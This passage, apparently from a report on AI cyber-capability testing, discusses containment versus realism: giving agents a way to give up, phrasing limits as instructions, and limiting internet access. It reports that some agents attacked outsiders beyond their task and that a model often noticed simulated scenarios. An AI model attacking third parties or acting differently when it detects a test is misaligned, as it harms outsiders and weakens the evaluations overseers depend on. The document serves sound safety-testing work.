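Checking that a task is solvable may be impractical for a benchmark like ExploitGym, where nobody has a working exploit for every flaw. It also would not have prevented every incident at AISI, since some agents attacked outsiders even when they could have solved the task as intended. Offering agents an acceptable way to give up would help with both problems, and the models in Anthropic's replays often took that option when they had it.

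Written limits are easier to add. Anthropic asks testers to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, "You should not access the internet" still works as a rule, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and can mislead the model, as it did in Anthropic's tests.

### Realism against containment

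Tighter controls can make a test less like a real attack. Attackers can look up new flaws, download tools and contact people, so a model that cannot do these things during a test may seem less dangerous than it is. A developer who relies on the result could release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Artifactory was a compromise between realism and containment.

Testers seem to lose little by disconnecting a network from the internet when they are measuring skill inside that network. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run without internet access, and testers can supply tools in advance. The loss is greater when the skill depends on the internet, as when OpenAI's agents looked up a recently published exploit on 19 July and adapted it. Anthropic therefore allows some connected tests, but only after working with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect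 and halt a run that goes out of bounds.

Testing how a model treats strangers is harder. Testers cannot responsibly let an agent deceive real people, so they have to simulate them. A capable model may notice the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's exercises. Simulated tests may therefore be less informative about what a model would do to a real person.

There is a good case for putting containment first when testing a model's skill. A tester can treat a score from a closed network as a minimum and run further tests, but cannot undo a break-in at another company.
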